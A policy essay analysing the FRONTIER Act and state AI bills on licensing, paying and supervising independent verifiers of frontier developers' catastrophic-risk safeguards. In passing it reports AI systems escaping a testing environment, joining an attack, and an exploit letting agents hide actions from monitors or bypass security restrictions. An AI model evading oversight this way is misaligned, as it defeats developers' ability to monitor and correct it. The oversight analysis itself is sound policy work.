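One argument for letting the thresholds rise is that, as computing power gets cheaper, more companies will cross a fixed line, including some whose models are well behind the best. JD Supra cites a projection of around 30 models above 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and more than 200 by the beginning of 2030. But more efficient training is a reason to lower the thresholds, since it lets developers reach a dangerous level of capability with less computing power. The bill directs the Under Secretary to consider algorithmic efficiency when setting thresholds but does not allow the Under Secretary to lower them, which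 is the adjustment that greater efficiency would most obviously require.

California avoids the one-way rule but gives its officials less power. Its Department of Technology reviews SB 53's definitions every year and recommends updates, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general adjust the definition by regulation. An analysis for the California State Assembly lists several changes made to meet opponents' concerns, including removing that power, raising the revenue threshold from $100 million, and dropping a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

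Both King and the Canary Institute want federal officials to be able to lower the computing threshold. King would also cover any model that scored highly on at least one of several benchmarks, or standard tests, chosen by the Department of Commerce. This would catch a model that fell below the computing threshold but was unusually good at biology or hacking. However, a developer can estimate computing power before training but learns the benchmark scores only afterwards, and it could deliberately train a model to score badly. Benchmarks would therefore work better alongside the computing threshold than in place of it. If the combined rule covered some harmless models, officials with technical knowledge could quickly exempt them, an option that Brundage and colleagues raise.

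### What counts as a catastrophe

An IVO under the FRONTIER Act would assess only catastrophic risk. The bill defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will play a significant part in "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or in property damage or loss above $1 billion. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

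- gives help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

This leaves out some serious harms. If AI agents stole $10 million from each of 200 companies in unrelated thefts, the total would be $2 billion, but no single incident would reach the threshold. If a model helped a terrorist plan a bombing with ordinary explosives, the bombing would probably not count either, since explosives are not on the list of weapons and a person would be in charge. The bill also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and it excludes losses in share value, so a stock market crash caused by an AI system might not count.

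The exclusion for public information could cause the most trouble. It covers any model output that is "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from another source, which makes sense for a fact in a textbook. But a model might be dangerous because it can assemble a working plan from facts scattered across hundreds of papers, and the bill does not make clear whether those papers contain the plan in a substantially similar form.

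Kalkar and colleagues object to the focus on catastrophic risk. They argue that it puts an agenda set by developers ahead of harms that are already common, and they want verifiers to examine AI systems where people use them. One model might both draft emails and screen job applicants, but only the screening may need an independent check. An IVO's finding would apply to one version of a system in one setting. Legislators would decide which uses need verification based on factors such as how severe and reversible the harm could be and whether existing oversight is sufficient.

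They are right that an employer would learn almost nothing from a catastrophic-risk assessment about whether a hiring tool is fair. But verifying deployed systems could not replace verifying developers, because some of the worst risks arise before deployment. Representative Erin Houchin, another sponsor, noted when introducing the bill that an advanced AI system had just broken out of its developer's testing environment. No employer or hospital could have verified that system, since the developer was still testing it. The FRONTIER Act's assessments would cover a developer's internal use of its models as well as their release.

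Brundage and colleagues take a middle position. They would have auditors examine the whole company and cover misuse, unintended behavior, information security and social effects such as addiction to AI. A broader scope would make each audit more useful to the public, but qualified verifiers are scarce, and those who must also study addiction have less time for biological weapons. I am inclined to put everyday harms in a separate statute, with verifiers who know the relevant industry.

 

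### Whether the benefits outweigh the risk

The IVO's main task is to decide whether the developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) similarly states as its first principle that interventions should balance the technology's benefits and material risks, but its advice is for policymakers who are choosing rules. The FRONTIER Act would have a private verifier weigh benefits against risks for particular models.

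An invented example shows how hard that could be. Suppose a model would bring $20 billion in benefits over a year, and the only catastrophe it could cause is an engineered pandemic that kills a million people. If the verifier values each life at $10 million, the loss would be $10 trillion. The bill gives no formula, but a natural approach is to multiply the loss by its probability and compare the result with the benefits:

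| Estimated probability in a year | Expected loss | Anticipated benefits | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $10 billion | $20 billion | Acceptable |
| 3 in 1,000 | $30 billion | $20 billion | Unacceptable |
| 3 in 1,000 | $30 billion | $40 billion | Acceptable |

The verdict changes at a probability of 1 in 500, where the expected loss equals the $20 billion in benefits. A verifier would struggle to tell whether a model is above or below that threshold. With only a track record to go on, it would need about 1,500 comparable models to run for a year each without a catastrophe before it could be 95% confident that the yearly probability was below 1 in 500. Far fewer frontier models exist, and each new one differs from the last.

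Another problem is that a developer can pass by forecasting larger benefits without making the model any safer, as the table's last row shows. The bill doesn't specify whose benefits count, or whether to subtract benefits that people could already get from a rival's model. The developer and its customers would receive much of the benefit, while a pandemic could kill people who had never used the model.

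The test also does not require cheap improvements. The model in the example passes at a probability of 1 in 1,000. If a $50 million safeguard would halve that risk, it would prevent $5 billion in expected losses, but the developer could skip it and still meet the definition. A better test would also require any further safeguard that would prevent more harm than it costs.

The bill does not say how confident the verifier must be that the benefits outweigh the risk, though the words "adequate to ensure" suggest that it needs some confidence. Requiring confidence would count doubt about these estimates against the developer, while accepting a best guess would leave the public bearing more of the danger that the guess is wrong.

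An unfavorable assessment does not by itself stop a release, so in practice the public would bear much of the uncertainty. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), correctly objects that the bill lets companies decide whether to release a risky model. He also objects that it leaves the cost-benefit analysis to them. That is not quite right for the largest developers, since the sponsors' summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan describes the test as the benchmark for the IVO's assessment. For developers below the top tier, the bill does not require anyone outside the company to apply the test.

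### Who should set the standard

Legislators could avoid the balancing test by having verifiers check each developer against its own framework. SB 53 also relies on company frameworks, but it does not require audits. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) defends this approach on the grounds that rules written too early may entrench ineffective policies, while waiting may leave people unprotected. If companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, governments can learn from it. However, as with the Illinois audits, developers can set themselves weak standards, and competition gives them a reason to do so.

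An agency could set the standard instead. It could, for example, cap the yearly probability that a model causes a catastrophe, or require specific safeguards once a model can help someone make a biological weapon. Every developer would then face the same standard, and voters could at least hold elected officials responsible for it. But the agency might lack the expertise to write good rules or fail to keep them current. King praises the FRONTIER Act for keeping detailed technical standards out of the statute, because criteria that suit today's models will soon be out of date. How much of this choice Congress may delegate to an agency is a separate constitutional question.

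The third option is for verifiers to propose the standard. The FRONTIER Act combines all three. The developer writes its framework, the Under Secretary sets minimum requirements for frameworks and assessments, and each IVO proposes the benchmarks and methods it will use. The Under Secretary may license an IVO only after finding every element of its plan adequate.

This arrangement lets verifiers try different methods, but it could also let them make different value judgments. In the example above, if the probability is 3 in 1,000, an IVO that valued a life at $4 million would estimate the expected loss at $12 billion and approve the model, while one that used $10 million would reject it. Developers would have a reason to hire the first. The Under Secretary could prevent this by fixing the nontechnical assumptions, such as the value of a life and the required level of confidence, and leaving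 the choice of tests to the IVOs. Kalkar and colleagues favor a similar division, in which a separate body sets minimum requirements and IVOs do not decide which risks warrant intervention.

### Whether the science can support a verdict

Verifiers can already judge some parts of a developer's safety program. Security auditors have well-established methods for testing whether intruders can break into a company's network, although Brundage and colleagues say methods for assessing how well a company protects its models are much less developed. Outside evaluators also test what models can do and, increasingly, how they tend to behave.

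A verdict on the whole program is much harder to reach. Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels of assurance, the highest of which lets the auditor rule out that the company is deceiving it about anything important. In January 2026 they judged that the top two levels were not yet feasible, and found that outside evaluators had done little work on whether safeguards are sufficient against a clearly defined threat. Someone at Fathom who supports IVOs concedes in the Washington Examiner article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* that "we're nowhere near the science serious oversight needs".

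Other industries can check their methods against data. Kalkar and colleagues note that the US nuclear regulator's guidance covers comparing computer predictions of reactor accidents with experimental data. An AI verifier has no comparable data on models that escape human control and cause a catastrophe, and nobody should try to produce it by experiment.

A rough estimate can still be enough if the model is far from the threshold. If the model in the example had a one-in-a-million chance of causing the pandemic, the expected loss would be $10 million. The estimate could be wrong by a factor of 1,000 and the model would still pass. METR's judgment that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low catastrophic risk may be an example. Estimating the risk gets harder as models become more capable, because the verifier can no longer rely on their limitations and has to know how well the safeguards work.

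The law should therefore let a verifier report that it has too little evidence to decide. Kalkar and colleagues want a well-supported finding of insufficient evidence to be a valid outcome, so that developers cannot pass by withholding information. The FRONTIER Act requires an IVO to describe the limits of its assessment, but does not specify what happens if those limits prevent a verdict. A statute could treat a finding of insufficient evidence as a failure to show adequate mitigation, at least for a model with dangerous capabilities. This would give the developer a reason to produce better evidence.

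### Whether the test is too vague

Under the Constitution's guarantee of due process, courts can strike down a law so vague that people can't tell what it requires or officials can enforce it arbitrarily. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that covered crimes that posed a "serious potential risk" of injury. The law left judges unsure how to estimate the risk and how much risk was enough. A challenger could raise the same two objections to the FRONTIER Act.

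But the challenge would probably fail against the bill as written. *Johnson* concerned a criminal sentencing law that made judges imagine the typical version of a crime. The Court said it did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to real conduct, and an IVO would examine a real company. The Court also held in *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982) that economic regulation faces a less strict vagueness test, partly because businesses can ask regulators for clarification. Here the Under Secretary's rules could supply much of the missing detail.

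More importantly, the bill does not fine a developer for failing the balancing test. Its daily penalties apply to more definite duties, such as retaining an IVO, giving it access and responding to its reports. A developer would therefore find it hard to argue that the test penalizes it without fair warning.

An IVO would have a stronger complaint. The Under Secretary must revoke its license if the models it verified fail to achieve acceptable mitigation, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer failed to correct it adequately. An IVO could follow its approved plan carefully and still lose its license because the Under Secretary weighed the benefits differently. Regulations that fixed the main assumptions in advance would reduce this risk. They would matter even more if Congress strengthened the bill so that a failed assessment blocked a release or led to a fine, because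 developers could then bring the vagueness challenge themselves.

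## Choosing, paying and supervising the verifiers

A verifier has to know enough to find a serious problem and be free to report it. The FRONTIER Act's federal license for IVOs is meant to ensure both. But the Act lets each developer hire its own IVO from the license holders, and a license does little to stop an IVO from going easy on a client it wants to keep.

### Getting a license

An applicant starts by submitting a plan to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, the plan must set out:

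- the benchmarks, technologies and methods the applicant will use to assess a developer's safeguards;
- how it will prescribe corrections and check that the developer makes them;
- how it will keep its methods up to date as the technology changes;
- which subcontractors it will use;
- the technical qualifications of its staff and subcontractors.

The Under Secretary then has to make at least two findings, one of which is that every element of the plan is adequate to ensure that the models the IVO assesses achieve acceptable risk mitigation. No plan could meet this test if it were read literally, because an IVO can only recommend a safeguard and the developer decides whether to adopt it. The Under Secretary would presumably ask whether the plan would reveal inadequate mitigation, and Congress could make that the test instead.

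The other finding is that the applicant has demonstrated its independence "from the artificial intelligence industry", a phrase the bill doesn't define. Read strictly, it would mean that an IVO lost its independence as soon as a developer paid it, while a looser reading might let Accenture's AI business, Faculty, qualify even though Accenture runs a joint business group with Anthropic. The Under Secretary's regulations would have to define independence, and must at least require IVOs to report their sources of funding and audit their own staff and leaders for conflicts of interest.

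Independence is also difficult to judge in individuals. Kalkar and colleagues describe a small pool of qualified evaluators that overlaps heavily with the developers' own staff and contractors. Many of these people know each other and think about AI risk in similar ways. An engineer who left OpenAI last year may know where to look for problems there but still own shares in the company. Kalkar and colleagues favor barring evaluators from assessing any company in which they or their immediate family hold equity. That seems better than excluding all former employees, who can sell their shares and whose expertise an IVO can't easily replace. Shared assumptions are a harder problem, and hiring some people from fields such as nuclear safety would probably help more than requiring more disclosure.

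An IVO may subcontract parts of an assessment, so applicants do not need expertise in every field. An audit firm, for example, could bring in specialists in biological weapons. The IVO remains responsible for the whole report, and its subcontractors must follow the same conflict-of-interest rules.

### Losing the license

The Under Secretary must revoke a license if the IVO's plan was materially misleading, if the IVO departed from the plan in a way that impaired its work, or if it lost its independence. Obsolete methods and breaches of the IVO's other duties are also grounds. The most consequential ground is that models verified by the IVO fail to achieve acceptable mitigation.

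An IVO can escape that last rule only by showing that it identified the fault in a report and recommended adequate corrections, and that the failure happened because the developer didn't make them, not because of any deficiency in the IVO's own work. Since the bill protects licensed IVOs from almost all lawsuits, the license is the main thing an IVO has to lose.

Minnesota's bill would revoke a verifier's license after a verified model caused harm. The FRONTIER Act's test is whether the mitigation was adequate, which is fairer in principle because harm depends partly on luck. A careful IVO may approve a model that has only a tiny chance of causing a disaster but causes one anyway, while a careless IVO may approve a much more dangerous model that never does. In practice, though, officials may not reopen an old assessment until something has gone wrong, and by then the danger will look more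 obvious than it was.

The rule gives an IVO a good reason to report faults early and be specific about the remedy, but also a reason to report too much. An IVO that lists 200 possible weaknesses has better protection than one that concentrates on the three most important, but the developer may struggle to tell which are urgent. The Under Secretary could reduce this problem by requiring IVOs to rank their findings by severity.

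More seriously, the rule penalizes IVOs for admitting mistakes. Suppose an IVO approves a developer's safeguards in January and discovers in March that it missed a way around them. It reports the problem at once, and the developer fixes it within a week. The models still "have failed to achieve" acceptable mitigation for two months, and the developer did not refuse to correct anything, so the bill, read literally, requires the Under Secretary to revoke the IVO's license. The IVO must by law report such a discovery within seven days, but it would be tempted to decide that it had not discovered anything. An exception for IVOs that promptly report their own errors would remove most of this temptation.

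Revocation may also be too drastic to use. The official who revokes a license will often be the one who approved the plan, and if there are only two or three IVOs, closing one could leave developers with nobody to hire. A similar problem arose in company auditing after the collapse of Arthur Andersen in 2002 left only four large accounting firms. Three years later, federal prosecutors agreed not to pursue a criminal case against KPMG over illegal tax shelters if it met their conditions, and many observers thought the prosecutors feared reducing the number to three.

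The bill sets no fines for IVOs, although the regulations could require corrective action in some cases. Kalkar and colleagues propose a more graduated system, in which the supervisor would review a sample of each IVO's work, including some chosen at random. The supervisor could accept the work, demand corrections or find it materially deficient. An IVO whose conclusions were unsupported would have to redo the analysis at its own expense, and one with serious or repeated failures could not take new assignments while the supervisor reviewed its status. A regulator is more likely to use graduated penalties, so IVOs are more likely to take them seriously.

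### What California and Illinois ask of verifiers

California's SB 813 covers similar ground to the federal bill but leaves its agency to write more of the criteria. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office says an IVO must be independent of the entities it assesses, which is a narrower requirement than independence from the industry. A firm that sold consulting services to Google could perhaps verify OpenAI under California's rule but not under the federal one.

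The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, called the criteria in SB 813 itself too thin because the bill does not require applicants to have a minimum level of experience, a record of comparable work, recognized accreditation or independently validated methods. That description is fair, but the agency can add such requirements by rule. The agency should be careful about requiring a track record, since hardly anyone in this field has one and the requirement could shut out good newcomers.

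From January 1, 2029, anyone who conducts a covered AI audit in California must be on the state's registry, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An auditor may not have any financial, business or employment relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. The state can remove violators from the registry and refer them to the attorney general. Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of these rules because the state's accountancy board already regulates them.

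The final law appears to have weaker limits than earlier drafts on auditors working for the developers they audit. Before the final amendments, the bill barred an auditor from working for a company in the 12 months before or after auditing it. The digest of the enacted law instead mentions a ban on seeking or accepting a job with the company during the audit. This rule may therefore do little to deter an auditor who hopes for a job offer soon after signing a favorable report.

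Illinois requires much less. An auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards, share no financial interest with the developer, and show competence, including experience with experts in frontier model safety. James and Chase Malackowski, who co-founded an AI assurance company, point out in The Korea Times that this is the entire standard. Illinois has no license or registry for these auditors and no board to discipline them, so a developer can presumably rehire a careless auditor the next year.

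The FRONTIER Act has a nearly identical clause for its yearly compliance audits, but it also forbids developers to make payment depend on the result. Oddly, the bill has no such ban for IVOs, whose judgments matter more and are harder for others to check. The Under Secretary could add one through the conflict-of-interest rules, but Congress could settle the matter by adding a sentence to the bill.

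### When the developer picks and pays

The bill requires a very large developer to "retain" an IVO. It doesn't specify who pays, but "retain" ordinarily implies that the developer does. The bill also doesn't prevent a developer from replacing its IVO after a critical report. If two licensed IVOs are equally competent, the more lenient one will tend to get the contract.

Assessing a frontier developer involves many close judgments, such as whether a test was realistic enough or a safeguard strong enough. An assessor who wants the contract renewed may decide most of them in the client's favor while honestly believing each decision was right.

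Refusing fees does not make a verifier fully independent. Stan (2026) reports in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face used about $400,000 in credits that OpenAI gave it for running OpenAI's models. METR therefore depended on the company under investigation for computing and for one of its main research tools, a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack.

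A nonprofit would find $400,000 a large expense, but it is at most 0.004% of the $10 billion or more that each company in the FRONTIER Act's top tier has spent on AI in three years. The expense is therefore a poor reason to limit investigations of these companies. A statute could require developers to supply a reasonable amount of computing on request, with the regulator settling disputes about what is reasonable. The verifier would then be entitled to the computing and would not owe the company a favor.

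### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to reduce this conflict comes from pollution control. Many industrial plants in the western Indian state of Gujarat had to choose and pay a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year test of a different system, run with the regulator on 473 plants.

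They randomly selected about half of the plants for the new system and left the others under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- **Random assignment.** Plants could no longer choose their auditors.
- **Central payment.** Auditors received a flat fee from a common pool.
- **Back-checks.** Other technical staff returned to a random sample of plants to repeat the measurements.
- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the back-checks.

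Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a kind of air pollution, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time also reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come just from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

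Plants in the new system also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest fall relative to the differences between plants. The worst polluters made the largest cuts. The regulator later adopted random assignment as policy.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each change contributed. AI developers are also harder to audit than chimneys, because a second inspector can measure the same smoke but nobody can measure the true probability that a model will cause a catastrophe. Back-checks would still work for parts of an AI assessment. A second team could repeat a test of whether a model gives dangerous help with biology, or check whether the records support the first team's description of an incident.

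Random assignment doesn't require a large number of IVOs. If there were only two, the regulator could assign one to each developer by coin toss, and neither could win clients by being lenient. The regulator would have to keep each IVO with the same developer for a few years, because learning how a developer works takes time.

The FRONTIER Act has a weak form of the back-check. The Under Secretary may at any time order an extra assessment to reproduce or validate earlier findings. But the bill doesn't require these checks to be regular or random, or require a different IVO to perform them. Congress could strengthen the bill by having a second IVO repeat a random sample of each assessment every year.

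### Rating agencies and company auditors

Credit rating agencies, which estimate how likely borrowers are to repay, show what can happen when a government gives private judgments legal weight but lets the rated companies buy them. Investors paid for most ratings until the early 1970s, when the agencies began charging the companies whose bonds they rated. Federal regulators then designated certain agencies and used their ratings in financial rules, so a high rating became valuable even to a buyer who doubted its accuracy.

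Kalkar and colleagues recount that before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that did not get the top rating for a package of mortgages from one agency could go to another. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) found that 83% of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. The agencies had official status, expert staff and reputations to protect, much the same advantages that an IVO license would confer, but these did not make their ratings reliable.

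In 2010 the Senate voted to change who chose the agencies, by creating a board that would assign one to each new security of this kind. The final Dodd-Frank Act replaced that plan with a study, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) never adopted the system. The same could happen with IVOs if legislators leave it to a regulator to fix their selection later.

Company auditing is a more encouraging case, although the client still pays the auditor. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid Arthur Andersen $25 million to audit its accounts and $27 million for other services, so an honest audit could have cost Andersen more than the audit fee. The profession largely supervised itself through peer review, and Andersen passed a review by its rival Deloitte in January 2002, a month after Enron went bankrupt.

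The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 changed several of these conditions:

| | Before 2002 | After 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | Often management in practice | Independent directors on the board's audit committee |
| Consulting for audit clients | Few limits | Ban on many services |
| Lead partner | Could stay longer under the profession's own rules | Must rotate after five years |
| Supervision | Peer review | Inspections by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) |
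| Payment | Client pays | Client pays |

In 2023, the PCAOB found that in about 46% of the audits it inspected, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so the figure overstates the problem across the profession. But it still suggests that reputation and legal liability do not guarantee careful work, even in an established profession with detailed standards.

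Some of these reforms would transfer easily to AI. Kalkar and colleagues would bar IVOs from selling advice or repair work to the companies they evaluate. A statute could also copy the SEC's rule that a company must disclose when it changes auditors and whether it had disagreed with the old one. A developer could still dismiss a critical IVO, but it would have to do so publicly.

The ban on selling advice would not remove every conflict of interest. The FRONTIER Act requires an IVO to recommend corrections and later judge whether the developer's response is adequate. If the developer does exactly what the IVO recommended, the IVO is partly assessing its own idea, which is another good reason for a second organization to check some of the work.

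### Four ways to pay

Debates about independence often treat payment and selection as one question. They are separate, and a statute can combine them in several ways:

| Model | Who chooses the verifier | Who pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client pays | Developer | Developer | Rewards leniency |
| Assignment by the regulator | Regulator | Developer | Officials may play favorites |
| Pooled levy | Separate fund | All covered developers | The industry may try to influence the fund |
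| Public funding | Government | Taxpayers | Depends on yearly budgets |

In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority can already require an expert review of a bank or other financial firm, choose the reviewer itself and make the firm pay. This arrangement is simple and costs taxpayers little. However, if a regulator assigned AI verifiers the same way, an official could assign a hostile verifier to a developer they disliked, or give most of the work to a politically friendly verifier. Choosing at random from the qualified candidates would limit both abuses.

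Kalkar and colleagues prefer a compulsory pooled fund. Developers would pay into it in advance, and an administrator that neither they nor the IVOs controlled would invite bids. The administrator would exclude bidders that lacked the skills or security for the job before comparing prices. A developer could object to an IVO over a documented conflict of interest or a gap in its qualifications, but could not pick a replacement. The fund would pay IVOs at agreed milestones, with no bonus for a favorable finding or for discovering more faults, and would keep a reserve for repeating assessments.

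The PCAOB has been cited as a model, but the comparison is imperfect. Companies pay a levy to support the PCAOB, which supervises auditors, but each company still hires and pays its own auditor. The fees that drug companies pay to the Food and Drug Administration likewise fund the agency's own reviewers. Both examples show that the government can make an industry pay for oversight, but not that a fund can manage private verifiers well. Gujarat's central payment of auditors is better evidence on that point.

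If only about five companies pay a levy, each would contribute a large share, and together they could press Congress to shrink the fund. They could easily afford the levy, though. An annual assessment of $20 million per developer, an invented but generous figure, would be about 0.6% of the yearly AI spending of a company that barely qualified for the top tier.

If taxpayers funded verification, verifiers would take no money from developers. But Congress might cut the budget after a change of government, and the public would be paying to check risks that profitable companies create. Taxpayer funding makes more sense as a supplement, for instance to help new verifiers start up. A company could also fund an independent trust, as Meta did when it put $130 million into one for the board that reviews its content decisions. Kalkar and colleagues note that such a trust still depends on the company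 to top it up.

Anthropic has supported financial separation in principle. A California Assembly committee's 2026 analysis of SB 813 quotes Anthropic's proposal that the government fund evaluators or arrange pooled funding, so that they do not depend on any one developer. Meanwhile, Anthropic pays Faculty directly. This is consistent with its proposal, since no pool exists, but it shows why developers are unlikely to solve the problem by themselves.

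For the handful of companies in the top tier, the best arrangement is probably for the regulator to assign verifiers at random and for a levy to fund them. If Congress could enact only one of these, it should choose random assignment, because a verifier that cannot win or lose a client through its findings has much less reason to please the client, even if the client pays it directly.

Supervising the verifiers also costs money. California's Government Operations Agency estimated that an earlier version of the auditor registry would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). The FRONTIER Act makes large developers pay fees, but only to cover their own registration. Extending the fees to cover licensing and inspecting IVOs would take only a small change to the text.

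### Whether enough verifiers exist

No government in the United States appears to have licensed or designated an IVO yet, and nobody has an authoritative count of the organizations that could qualify. The obvious candidates are large accounting firms and specialist groups such as METR. The accounting firms know how to compare conduct with a written standard but have less expertise in frontier models, and many sell AI consulting. The specialist groups understand the models but are small. METR's team at Anthropic has six members, so staffing similar teams at five developers would take 30 people with rare skills.

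The Malackowskis argue that many specialist groups could not work in Illinois because they have research relationships with the developers. That probably goes too far, since the law forbids a financial interest and not every research relationship involves one. It is less clear whether free computing credits count as a financial interest, and Illinois would do well to clarify this before the first audits in 2028.

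A shortage of verifiers would have different effects under each statute. In California it would have no effect, because nobody has to hire an IVO. In Illinois the duty to hire an auditor begins on schedule, so a developer that can't find a good one may hire a poor one. Under the FRONTIER Act, the duty to hire an IVO never begins if the Under Secretary licenses none.

The federal bill has a worse problem if the Under Secretary licenses only one IVO. Every developer already in the top tier has one year to comply once the first IVO has room for a client. If that IVO could take only one client and no other IVO became available, four of the five developers would be unable to comply and could face penalties of up to $1 million a day. The single IVO could also charge almost anything. Congress should let the Under Secretary extend the deadline for a developer that has tried and failed to find an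 IVO, and have government experts do an interim assessment.

The bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, to report every year on how many IVOs exist, how independent they are, whether they can meet demand and what keeps others out of the market. But the first report would be due a year after enactment, possibly before any IVO had done any work.

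The Business Software Alliance argues that it is too early to officially designate verifiers, because methods vary with the system and the risk, and a state that designates verifiers now could favor techniques that turn out to be poor. It wants legislators to decide first which uses of AI need outside checks, and then to build on international standards and accreditation.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405* (2025) answers an earlier version of this objection by pointing to New York City, which in 2021 required audits of automated hiring tools. The committee credits that law with the growth of several AI auditing firms. The Malackowskis add the older examples of Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical products in Chicago in 1894, when faulty wiring was burning down buildings, and the federal securities laws of 1933 and 1934, which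 created a large demand for company auditors.

These examples give only limited support to the claim that demand creates a profession. States had been licensing accountants since 1896, so the securities laws expanded a profession that already existed. New York's audits mainly compare how often a tool selects people of different races and sexes, which is far easier than judging whether a model could escape human control. Demand also depends on enforcement. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers in New York and found published audits for only 18, partly because the law let employers decide whether it covered their tools.

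But firms won't train many verifiers without customers, so legislators who wait for a mature profession before requiring verification may wait indefinitely. The alliance itself complained in 2025 that AI auditors had no robust framework for professional conduct, and a licensing system can provide one. The alliance's stronger point is that an official title may suggest more competence than the holder has.

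A regulator could address that by licensing organizations only for work they can already do. Kalkar and colleagues would designate IVOs for defined categories and add requirements as methods improve. One organization might first get a license to check a developer's security, and another to test for dangerous biological capabilities. A lead IVO would be responsible for the combined report. The FRONTIER Act's rules on subcontracting would allow much of this, but its requirement that every element of a plan be adequate leaves little room for a provisional license. Congress could add one, limited to two years and to the subjects in which the applicant has shown competence.

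## What verifiers may see: searches, trade secrets and security

Even an independent verifier can reach the wrong conclusion if the developer controls what it sees. A compliance auditor can learn a lot from policies and sign-off records, but an adequacy assessor also has to study the models, safeguards and people who run them. Much of that material is secret for good reasons, and the Constitution limits a government's power to make a company share it.

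### What an adequacy assessment needs

Brundage and colleagues would give auditors access to model internals, training processes, governance records, staff and records of how the company divides its computing power. The depth of access would depend on the scope of the audit and on how much confidence its readers need. Different materials answer different questions:

| Material | What a verifier can learn from it |
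|---|---|
| The most capable internal models | What a model can do before release or without its safeguards |
| Models' raw written reasoning | Whether a model recognized a test or planned to deceive |
| Internal evaluations, including unpublished ones | Whether the published results are typical |
| Logs of AI agents working inside the company | How models behave outside tests, and what the monitoring misses |
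| Training records | Whether training taught the model to pass particular tests |
| Staff | Whether people follow the written procedures |

Developers have already given outside evaluators much of this access voluntarily. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. The companies gave evaluators access to their most capable internal models and the models' raw reasoning. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided internal documents, written answers and staff interviews. A statute could therefore require this kind of access without adding anything technically new, and the main change would be that a developer could not withdraw it after a critical report.

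A verifier rarely needs its own copy of a model's weights, the numbers the model learns in training. It can run its tests on the developer's computers and take away only the results. Avoiding extra copies matters because anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

### What deeper access has revealed

In October 2026, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against the company's intentions. Their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* relied only on the internal version of the company's August report. Their best guess was that the risk had been low in July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

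The internal version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) contained examples that the company had withheld from the public. These led Jurkovic and colleagues, who reviewed that version, to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public version has an appendix on the monitoring, but without the withheld examples, its readers would probably have overrated one of the safeguards that are supposed to catch a misbehaving model. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

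Similarly, when METR studied research speed at Anthropic, it compared the public report with the private version and other internal data. It found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

An unredacted report still contains only what the company knows and chose to write down. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a deeper review, which ran from July 21 to August 11. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI to examine how it monitors its AI agents, with access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. They found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions, and a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents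 to get around security restrictions. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. A review of documents alone would probably have missed flaws that OpenAI did not know about.

### What the FRONTIER Act grants

Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, a very large developer must give its IVO timely access to unredacted materials, records, staff, systems and any other information reasonably necessary for the assessment. This includes information about models the developer uses only internally. A developer that refuses risks a penalty of up to $1 million a day. Compliance auditors get a similar right of access.

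Developers may impose stricter security protocols on compliance auditors than on IVOs. They may forbid an auditor to take notes or copy documents, and may require it to read all documents on site. Restrictions on an IVO must be reasonable and "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. This limit on developers makes sense, because an IVO could hardly defend a complex judgment about risk without notes.

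The IVO clause omits three grounds that the auditor clause includes: cybersecurity, national security and public safety. A developer could still protect model weights, which are presumably trade secrets. But a test result showing how to make a virus more contagious might not be a trade secret, and the developer should be able to keep it on its premises. Congress could fix this by adding the missing grounds.

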